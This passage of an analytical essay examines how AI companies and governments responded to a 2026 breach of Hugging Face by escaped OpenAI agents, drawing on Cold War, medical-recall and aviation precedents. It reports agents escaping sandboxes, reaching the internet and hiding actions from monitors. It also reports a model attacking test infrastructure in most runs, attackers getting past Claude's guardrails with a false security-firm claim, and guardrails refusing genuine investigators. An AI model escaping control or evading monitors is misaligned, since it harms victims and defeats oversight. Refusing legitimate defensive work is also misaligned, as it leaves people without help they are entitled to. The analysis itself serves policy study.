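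By then the United States had spent four years responding. It approved development of the Minuteman missile in early 1958 and brought forward the submarine-launched Polaris missile by several years. Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and the teaching of science and languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, rose from $40 million to $134 million in a single year.

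Not all of the American response to Sputnik was racing. Funding student loans did not make missiles less safe, and supporters of federal aid to education had wanted it long before they could cite Sputnik as a military reason for it. The missile programmes are a clearer case of racing, although the first American ICBM was already a top priority before 1957. They also continued to grow after the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles proved mistaken. Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, yet the next month Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in place.

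### DeepSeek as a Sputnik moment

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). It came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

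As with the missile gap, people overestimated what the rival had done. News reports said DeepSeek had built its R1 model for less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model that R1 was based on, not research, staff or chip purchases. But R1 was real and anyone could test it, whereas most of the feared Soviet missiles did not exist.

The effect on policy is harder to trace than in 1958. The day after R1 came out, Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres. Two days later he signed an order to remove what his administration saw as barriers to American AI. Both came before the markets panicked and must have been in preparation before R1 appeared.

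Later steps fit the Sputnik comparison better. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. In April the government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. In July it reversed that decision and published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. But in its next budget the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's funding by more than half, the opposite of what happened after Sputnik. DeepSeek probably strengthened a competitive policy that the administration had already chosen. The scare also came from a rival's success, not from anything going wrong with the model.

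### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1961 the American government announced that it was well ahead in nuclear weapons. The gap was real, and many historians think it was one reason Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

The United States discovered the missiles in October and blockaded the island. On 27 October, officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, by some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at the American ships trying to force it to the surface. The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

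The Cuban missile crisis frightened both the American and Soviet governments, and each could see that the other was frightened too. It also showed how slowly they communicated, since one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

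Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, partly because the public feared radioactive fallout. A complete ban failed over how to detect underground tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Tests in the atmosphere could be detected from far away, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. This fits Abraham and colleagues' argument that restraint depends on being able to check what the other side is doing.

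Neither agreement limited the number of weapons. The American stockpile grew from about 25,500 warheads in 1962 to a peak of 31,255 in 1967, according to declassified figures. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 3,300 in 1962 to more than 8,000 in 1967 and peaked at around 40,000 in 1986, according to outside estimates. Both countries kept testing underground, and Kennedy promised his military chiefs a vigorous underground testing programme to win their support for the treaty. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

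The Cuban missile crisis may even have encouraged the Soviet build-up. Soon afterwards, a senior Soviet diplomat reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union might have built more missiles anyway, since it was far behind. But it had backed down from a position of weakness, and could as naturally have concluded that it needed to catch up as that it should show restraint.

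An AI near miss would differ from the 1962 crisis, when the danger was a war between two governments and each could reduce it by giving way. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could cause harm even if no rival wanted a conflict, and a hotline would help only if someone noticed in time. Tests of dangerous AI models are also much harder to detect from outside than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

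### When a competitor recalls its product

In 2005 the American company Guidant recalled several of its best-selling implantable defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms, after patients died. It then submitted no new defibrillators for approval for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in rapid succession.

Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, examined whether this was typical. They used US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records for 2003 to 2015, with 16,456 submissions for incremental products, such as simple catheters, and 191 for major new ones. For each submission, they separately counted the company's and its competitors' serious and moderately serious recalls over the previous 24 months. They then estimated how these counts related to the time between a company's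 submissions, allowing for lasting differences between companies and products and for changes from year to year.

Companies tended to submit products more slowly when they had more recalls of their own, and faster when their competitors had more. For incremental products, a one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' recalls was associated with a submission about 42 days sooner, compared with an average gap of 160 days. The same increase in a company's own recalls was associated with a delay of about 76 days. *Failures and Innovation*, a version of the study by Ball, Macher and Stern that uses a different statistical model, found effects in the same directions.

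These figures are probably too large. Ball and colleagues scaled up the effect of a 1 per cent increase in recalls to an increase of one standard deviation, which is more than the average number of recalls. If we apply their estimates to the whole increase, starting from the average, competitors' recalls bring a submission forward by about 28 days, and a company's own recalls delay it by about 39. A standard deviation in competitors' recalls is more than 400 recalls, summed over all of a company's competitors. By their calculation, a single recall by a competitor brings a submission forward by about a tenth of a day.

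The response was larger among close rivals developing major products. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' recalls of the same type of product, about 12 recalls, was associated with submitting 335 days sooner, or about 240 days sooner if we apply the estimate directly. The difference was mainly among companies that work on many kinds of device, which may be better able to benefit from a competitor's problems. But the sample was small, and competitors' recalls as a whole had no statistically significant effect on major products.

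The study is an unpublished draft and cannot prove that the recalls caused the change. A growing market could have both more recalls and more new products, although the researchers tried to account for this by counting recent submissions. The study also does not show whether the faster products were less safe. The FDA reviewed all of them and normally required clinical trials for major products.

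Still, the suggested explanation is plausible. A recall often comes years after a type of device has proved itself, so it is better evidence about the manufacturer than about that type of device. The draft contrasts this with research by Joshua Krieger on drug development, where a competitor's failure can reveal that a whole approach may not work. That gives other companies a reason to retreat.

### When an airline crashes

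After a plane crash, some passengers switch to another airline and others may decide not to fly. Economists have tried to separate these reactions with event studies, which compare a company's share price after an event with the price expected from the rest of the market. The difference, called the abnormal return, shows how investors think the event will affect the company, but not whether the company becomes more careful.

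*The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) measured how much each airline's market overlapped with that of the airline whose plane had crashed. If passengers switched airlines, those with the most overlap should gain value relative to the others. If passengers distrusted flying in general, even airlines with no overlap should lose value. The study found evidence of both effects. It covered 22 crashes, and the airline involved lost an average of 2.67 per cent of its value over the day of the crash and the next two days, according to a review of earlier research in *From Airplane Crash to Stock Price Crash* (Spruit, 2016).

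The number of deaths seems to determine which reaction is stronger. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rival airlines gained after small accidents and lost after large ones. The table gives their results for 113 crashes, as Spruit reports them. Each range covers results measured over different numbers of days.

| Deaths in the crash | Rivals' abnormal return | Days after the crash |
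|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | +1.3% to +1.6% | 10 to 25 |
| 10 to 99 | −0.5% to −1.4% | 2 to 25 |
| More than 100 | −0.8% to −1.0% | 1 to 4 |

Ho and colleagues suggest that small accidents get less attention, so passengers worry only about the airline involved, while long coverage of a major disaster makes them afraid of flying. If they are right, the publicity that makes an incident highly visible also makes it more likely to hurt the whole industry. The results do not prove this, because crashes with more deaths also differ in ways other than coverage.

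In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, studied this and seven other events over the next six months, none of them fatal. Boeing's shares fell and those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose, even though the incidents were widely publicized. Investors apparently thought the problem was specific to Boeing and that airlines might buy from someone else. However, four of the eight events happened within 11 days in March, so the study cannot fully separate their effects.

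The damage also spread to some of Boeing's customers. Cró and colleagues found no significant effect on the shares of the 55 airlines they studied as a group, but shares fell at those that had many Boeing aircraft, were low-cost or had poor safety records. *The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines*, by Collings, Corbet and colleagues, similarly found that after two fatal 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's share price was linked to those of airlines with large orders for the aircraft. Companies that build products on an AI developer's model could be exposed in the same way.

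Investors' fear may pass quickly. Kaplanski and Levy (2010), in *Sentiment and stock prices*, estimated that an aviation disaster lowers the stock market's total value by more than $60 billion, while the actual losses are at most $1 billion. Prices began to recover within two days.

A crash may cost an airline too little in the long run to make it much safer. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that crashes before the United States deregulated its airlines had little or no effect on demand, and that later ones had only a weak effect. Airlines lost some market value, but far less than the crashes cost society, and insurance covered most of the direct costs. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the average loss of market value in that study at $4.5 million. The temporary loss of demand cost more, about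 $40 million in revenue for an average-sized jet airline.

### What decides how rivals react

Rivals are most likely to speed up when a failure looks like one company's fault and customers can easily buy from someone else. Guidant's competitors were in this position. The Hugging Face breach partly fits too, because OpenAI had left off monitoring that would probably have caught its agents earlier. But Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models, which made the breach look more like a problem with AI agents in general. Customers who conclude that no company can control its agents may buy fewer agents from every company.

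The breach also does not fit neatly into the pattern for air crashes. Nobody died and the agents reached little customer data, so the harm was like that of a small accident, after which rivals gain, but the breach drew the kind of attention a large accident does. Investors may react less to the harm or the attention than to what the breach showed the models could do. In this respect the breach was closer to Sputnik than to a plane crash, which does not reveal such capabilities.

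Whether governments race after a scare depends heavily on what they know about each other's capabilities. The United States built missiles against a Soviet force it could not count, and the test ban covered only explosions that each side could detect from a distance. Governments know less about one another's most advanced AI than the United States knew about Soviet missiles after 1961, so they can more easily believe exaggerated claims about a rival's lead and would have more trouble verifying an agreement.

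Safety rules also limit what a company can gain by hurrying. A competitor of Guidant could submit a new defibrillator sooner but could not sell one until the FDA approved it. An American AI developer needs no such approval to release a model, so it can respond to a rival's failure by cutting its own tests short.

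## Competition and restraint after the Hugging Face breach

In the five months after the breach, OpenAI twice stopped its most advanced training, and Anthropic suspended some of its own. Both companies also released new models within seven weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. In September the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, and President Trump rejected the idea.

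| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three break-ins by its own models |
| 7 August | OpenAI concludes that its unreleased model Astra may have critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
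| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes pauses in its own tests and training |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace across the industry |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models again |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes that training |
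| 30 November | Amodei proposes principles for legislation |

### OpenAI's August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly and then checked the remaining work item by item, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

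The pause that drew attention was in reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI learned of its role in the breach on 20 July, so the hold lasted less than six weeks. In mid-September, after OpenAI had restarted the run, The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* still described it as on hold.

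Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause, and OpenAI itself wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". Fortune (2026) also reported that in mid-August, with the largest run still on hold, OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting. This is consistent with a real pause, because researchers who cannot start a large run may start several small ones, and the count does not weight experiments by size. Still, a pause in one kind of training should not be taken for a pause in progress.

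OpenAI's new safeguards may slow it for longer than the pause did. It now monitors all RL training and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use. A rival that skips the monitoring saves that computing power, and this kind of advantage makes it hard for one company to stay cautious.

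The breach was also only one of two reasons for the August slowdown. The other was Astra, a model that took no part in the breach. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns.

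OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model, so it would probably have delayed parts of the work on Astra even without the Hugging Face breach. The two-week RL pause is easier to trace to the breach, because OpenAI says it used the time to fix the isolation of the training systems from which the agents had escaped.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. Part of the evidence came from a test modelled on the breach, in which agents facing the hardest ExploitGym tasks could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public product's safeguards, attempted this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and because the test was built around a known failure, it is weaker evidence about failures nobody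 has seen yet.

### The September pause

The August repairs were meant to stop a single compromised program from giving agents access to the internet. OpenAI had only begun to put some of them in place. On 20 September it again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

This pause lasted 11 days and also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI cut its research environments off from the internet, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents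 that were meant to be isolated from them. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker standard than finding no route at all. The company published this account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders could not examine the conditions for restarting beforehand.

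Three days before it resumed, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases a goal, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

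Outside checks were limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

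OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to Astra, that September. Shelving a release probably hurts a company more than an 11-day delay, since customers can see that the product is missing, so it is better evidence of restraint than either pause.

### Did anyone slow down because of a rival's incident?

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. A company that has just lost control of its agents has selfish reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits or a worse escape. The harder question in the models of racing is whether a company slows down after another company's failure.

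Anthropic comes closest, although it had three break-ins of its own to deal with. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests.

Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also paused the RL environments (sets of training tasks) it considered riskier for several weeks. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still awaited review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented Anthropic as doing the same as OpenAI.

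So OpenAI's incident affected Anthropic mainly by leading it to discover incidents of its own. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have paused on OpenAI's news alone. One change does look like a response to OpenAI's failure. Anthropic's models had got online through a misconfigured test, but the company wrote that OpenAI's case showed it should also strengthen the sandbox itself.

Guidant's competitors had less reason to doubt themselves than AI developers do when a rival fails. AI developers train and test similar models in similar ways, so a failure at one is a reason to suspect the others. A developer will give that reason less weight if it can persuade itself that bad management caused the rival's failure.

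Anthropic had also made some of its largest changes before the breach. In April it stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Separately, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic took these steps in response to what it could see inside the company rather than to a public scandal. The steps did not address tests run by third parties, where the July incidents happened.

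Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where it chooses safety over speed, from pacing across the field, which requires rivals and governments to coordinate. All the pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic were of the first kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory would change who the front-runner is without producing the wider deliberation Anthropic wants. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but it also follows from Tan's model if the rival is certain to continue.

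### The releases of September

Companies continued to release new models despite the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its pauses, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3. OpenAI built Astra on its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

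These releases are weak evidence that the breach sped up the race. Astra was far enough along by 7 August for OpenAI to test its cyber capabilities, so much of the work must have come before the breach or very soon after it. Companies plan large training runs long in advance, so a September release reflects decisions made in the spring more than anything learned in July.

Test scores are also inconclusive. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. OpenAI's Astra scored 61 on the company's general Intelligence Index at its release, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher, and Muse Spark 1.3 was also ahead of Astra. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber tests, the field that had caused the alarm. It solved 42.4 per cent of ExploitGym, against 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol,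 and all of a related test called ExploitBench, against 78.5 per cent.

A better test would be whether a rival started a training run early, or cut its safety work short, because OpenAI had paused. The releases cannot show that, but they do show that OpenAI could not easily stop. At least two competitors were ahead of its new flagship on the general index the day it came out, and customers tired of waiting could have switched to one of them.

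We also cannot tell how fast OpenAI would have moved without the breach. If it had planned to release Astra in August, the pause delayed the release by a few weeks. That would be real restraint, though much less than the extra year or two that Amodei soon asked for.

### Proposals to slow down together

The call for coordination began among employees. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published a week after OpenAI's disclosure, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

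Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma in the RAND report. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone at once. The letter was easy for people at rival companies to sign because it committed none of them to act first.

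Six weeks later, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI capabilities. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a slowdown because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei now thought another year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety.

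The breach was one of two reasons he had changed his mind. He warned that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. That would have worried him even without the breach. The resignation of an Anthropic scientist, Jacob Coxon, in the week before the essay may have affected its reception. Coxon had resigned with a public warning that AI companies might lose control of what they were building.

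The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the plan. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to that of employees, to check whether each company follows its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

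*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised the same access for evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared his idea that competitors should examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, linked the essay to his proposal for an industry body that would test models.

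"Hit the brakes" overstates this. Altman soon explained that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'" and that progress would remain rapid. He meant that development would be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases take substantial resources. The firmest commitment of the day was access for evaluators. Access does not slow development by itself, but it could matter later because, in most of the models, restraint depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing, and an evaluator working inside each company can see much more than a rival can.

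The companies also disagreed about how to begin. Amodei wanted waivers from antitrust law, which might otherwise prohibit competitors from coordinating their pace. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI until March, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier, so the two could just agree not to build superintelligence. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, similarly thinks other developers will find it hard to catch up with them. If that is right, two companies could slow the whole race. Meta's position on the Artificial Analysis index is some evidence against their having such a lead, although a general index may not measure what makes the leaders' unreleased models different.

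According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the investor Michael Burry called the companies' proposals self-serving. He argued that a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors who were catching up, and that talk of danger made the leading companies' technology sound more valuable before they sold shares to the public.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. On the day the essay was published, Altman said that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to do so in 2026 because of safety concerns. He may have given up little, since International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* also notes that OpenAI's finance chief had recently told staff that a sale could come as early as 2027. Musk, meanwhile, sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

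A planned share sale could push a company to speed up or to hold back, because investors dislike falling behind but would also dislike another break-in just before the sale. The motive Burry describes is plausible, but it would not make the danger less real. Anthropic later admitted, in its assessment of its own incidents, that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

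### China

Trump refused to slow AI significantly, arguing that the United States must not give up its lead over China. Alberto quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." If the only important danger is that China wins the race, the breach is no reason to slow down, even if it is evidence that American models are hard to control.

Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore wanted to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A wider American lead would give American companies more time to be careful.

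The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation is hostile, but it has a basis in the essay. Measures that give American developers time to slow down also give China a reason to speed up and depend less on American technology. Similarly, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, there is a level of danger at which the leading country is better off pausing but the trailing country still races.

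Open models complicate the plan further. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported deliberate pacing but insisted that both closed and open models must thrive, so that a handful of companies would not control AI. A limit on the pace of American companies would not bind Chinese developers of open-weight models. If customers moved to those models during an American slowdown, the United States would lose some of its lead. Banning the Chinese models in the United States would protect American companies only at home.

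The United States and China took a step towards cooperation later in September, when they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, the channel does not limit what either country builds, but it could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. The agreement suggests that fear of AI accidents had some effect on two governments that were otherwise competing.

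By late November, Amodei was asking for laws. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the principles Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

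Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, American developers should resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead.

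The two mostly disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei had written that an extra year or two of it could make a large difference, and a slowdown of that length might fit within the American lead over China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. On that view, no slowdown confined to American companies can be long enough, and a pause is useful largely for what it might persuade China to do.

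## More capable AI as the remedy

Lifland wants to hold back AI capabilities because they are dangerous. After the Hugging Face breach, other people saw the same danger and asked for more capable AI, or for fewer limits on existing AI. They argued that defenders need what attackers have, that a better model would not have made the mistake, and that only AI can check AI at this scale.

OpenAI used all three arguments within six weeks of disclosing its role. It invited security teams to apply for access to its models, announced training to make its next models behave better, and expanded its use of AI to monitor other AI. These steps may all be sensible, but the arguments depend on different facts, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

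### Defenders need what attackers have

The defensive argument has three premises: that attackers already have a capability or will soon have it whatever defenders do, that the capability is a real help in defence, and that giving it to defenders does not also give it to many new attackers.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) applies the argument to a case of misuse. Anthropic found that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, succeeding in a few cases. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Anthropic argued that it should keep developing and releasing such models because the abilities the attackers had misused also made Claude "crucial for cyber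 defense". It added that its own investigators had relied on Claude to analyse the attack.

This is a good reason for defenders to use Claude if attackers have something similar. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to build stronger models, because the attackers in this case were using Claude. Anthropic's best reply is that the attackers would otherwise have used another company's model. Anthropic thought the case probably reflected how people were using the most advanced models, including other companies', although it could see only how its own were used.

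Hugging Face, the victim, tried to use AI for defence. Its investigators wanted AI agents to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. They sent parts of the log, including real attack code, to commercial models, but the providers' guardrails, which block certain requests or make a model refuse them, stopped the work. According to Hugging Face, the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left its systems.

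Forlini reported in Fortune that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). In June, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), the Trump administration had used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a way around Fable's cyber guardrails. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its guardrails. Anthropic therefore had reason to be strict, since a provider could lose its right to sell a model by letting an attacker through but had lost very little by turning a defender away.

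David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, used the case to call for fewer limits. He saw no reason to stop American models from doing what Chinese models did without trouble, and thought the limits only made the United States less competitive. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that attackers don't respect guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to give them to everyone. The company was more cautious in its written disclosure. It said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to choose and check a model of their own before an attack.

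The espionage case also suggests checking who is asking, a different remedy from the one Sacks wanted. The attackers in that case got past Claude's guardrails partly by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing defences. Less than a year later, Anthropic's models refused to help real defenders. Checking users' identities could reduce both errors, while loosening the guardrails for everyone would correct only the second. OpenAI has a trusted-access programme of this kind and added Hugging Face to it after the breach. But a company has to join before it is attacked, and an intruder who steals a member's account gets the same access.

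Nvidia argued for open models on 27 July, when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 36 other companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. The alliance has since grown to more than 100 partners. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main evidence is that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and "contain the intrusion".

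By Hugging Face's own account, the model played a smaller part. GLM-5.2 reconstructed the attack from the log, while the company contained the intrusion by closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. The case is therefore good evidence that a capable model speeds up an investigation, but much weaker evidence that it stops an attack. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in open models, since it sells the chips that run them. Cost gave some American companies a further reason to oppose restrictions. Straight Arrow reported that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase were already using Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60 to 90 per cent less than American ones.

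Amodei objects to powerful open models because nobody can revoke or update them after release, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Nvidia replied that people can misuse closed models too. The espionage case supports both points. The attackers misused a closed model, but Anthropic could ban their accounts as it found them, over about ten days. Z.ai could not block the use of a copy of GLM-5.2 that someone had already downloaded.

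More capable AI is only one kind of defence. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly old lessons from the breach: isolate the machines that execute code, give each account as few permissions as possible, and replace credentials often. These measures would not have stopped every step, because the agents also used flaws that nobody knew about, but they would have made several steps harder. A company can also adopt them without a new model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists AI-enhanced defence as one of several responses to AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, along with backup systems, rapid repair plans, information sharing and compensation for victims.

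Three days after the company's disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the breach highlighted how good its models were at cybersecurity, although companies can't usually present losing control of a product as evidence of its quality. He wanted defenders to be able to use ten times as much computing power as anyone else, according to Forlini's *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Forlini noted that some observers suspected OpenAI of staging the event to advertise its models, but that there was no evidence for this. Still, the disclosure ended by encouraging defenders to apply for access to the models.

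### The same model on both sides

Whether defenders gain from a better model depends on how many flaws it finds, how many of those the defenders fix, and how long the fixes take. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

Suppose attackers and defenders of the same software use an old AI model and find the same 20 flaws on the same day. Attackers need 5 days to turn a flaw into a working attack. Defenders need 10 days to write a patch and another 20 to test and install it. Attackers can use each flaw for 25 days, so the total exposure is 500 flaw-days.

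A new model finds 60 flaws, including the original 20. It cuts the time for writing an attack or a patch to one day. Installation still takes 20 days because the defenders have to test each patch and cannot interrupt their systems whenever they like. If the defenders miss a flaw, they discover it and start on the patch when attackers first use it.

| Who has the new model | Calculation | Exposure in flaw-days |
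|---|---|---|
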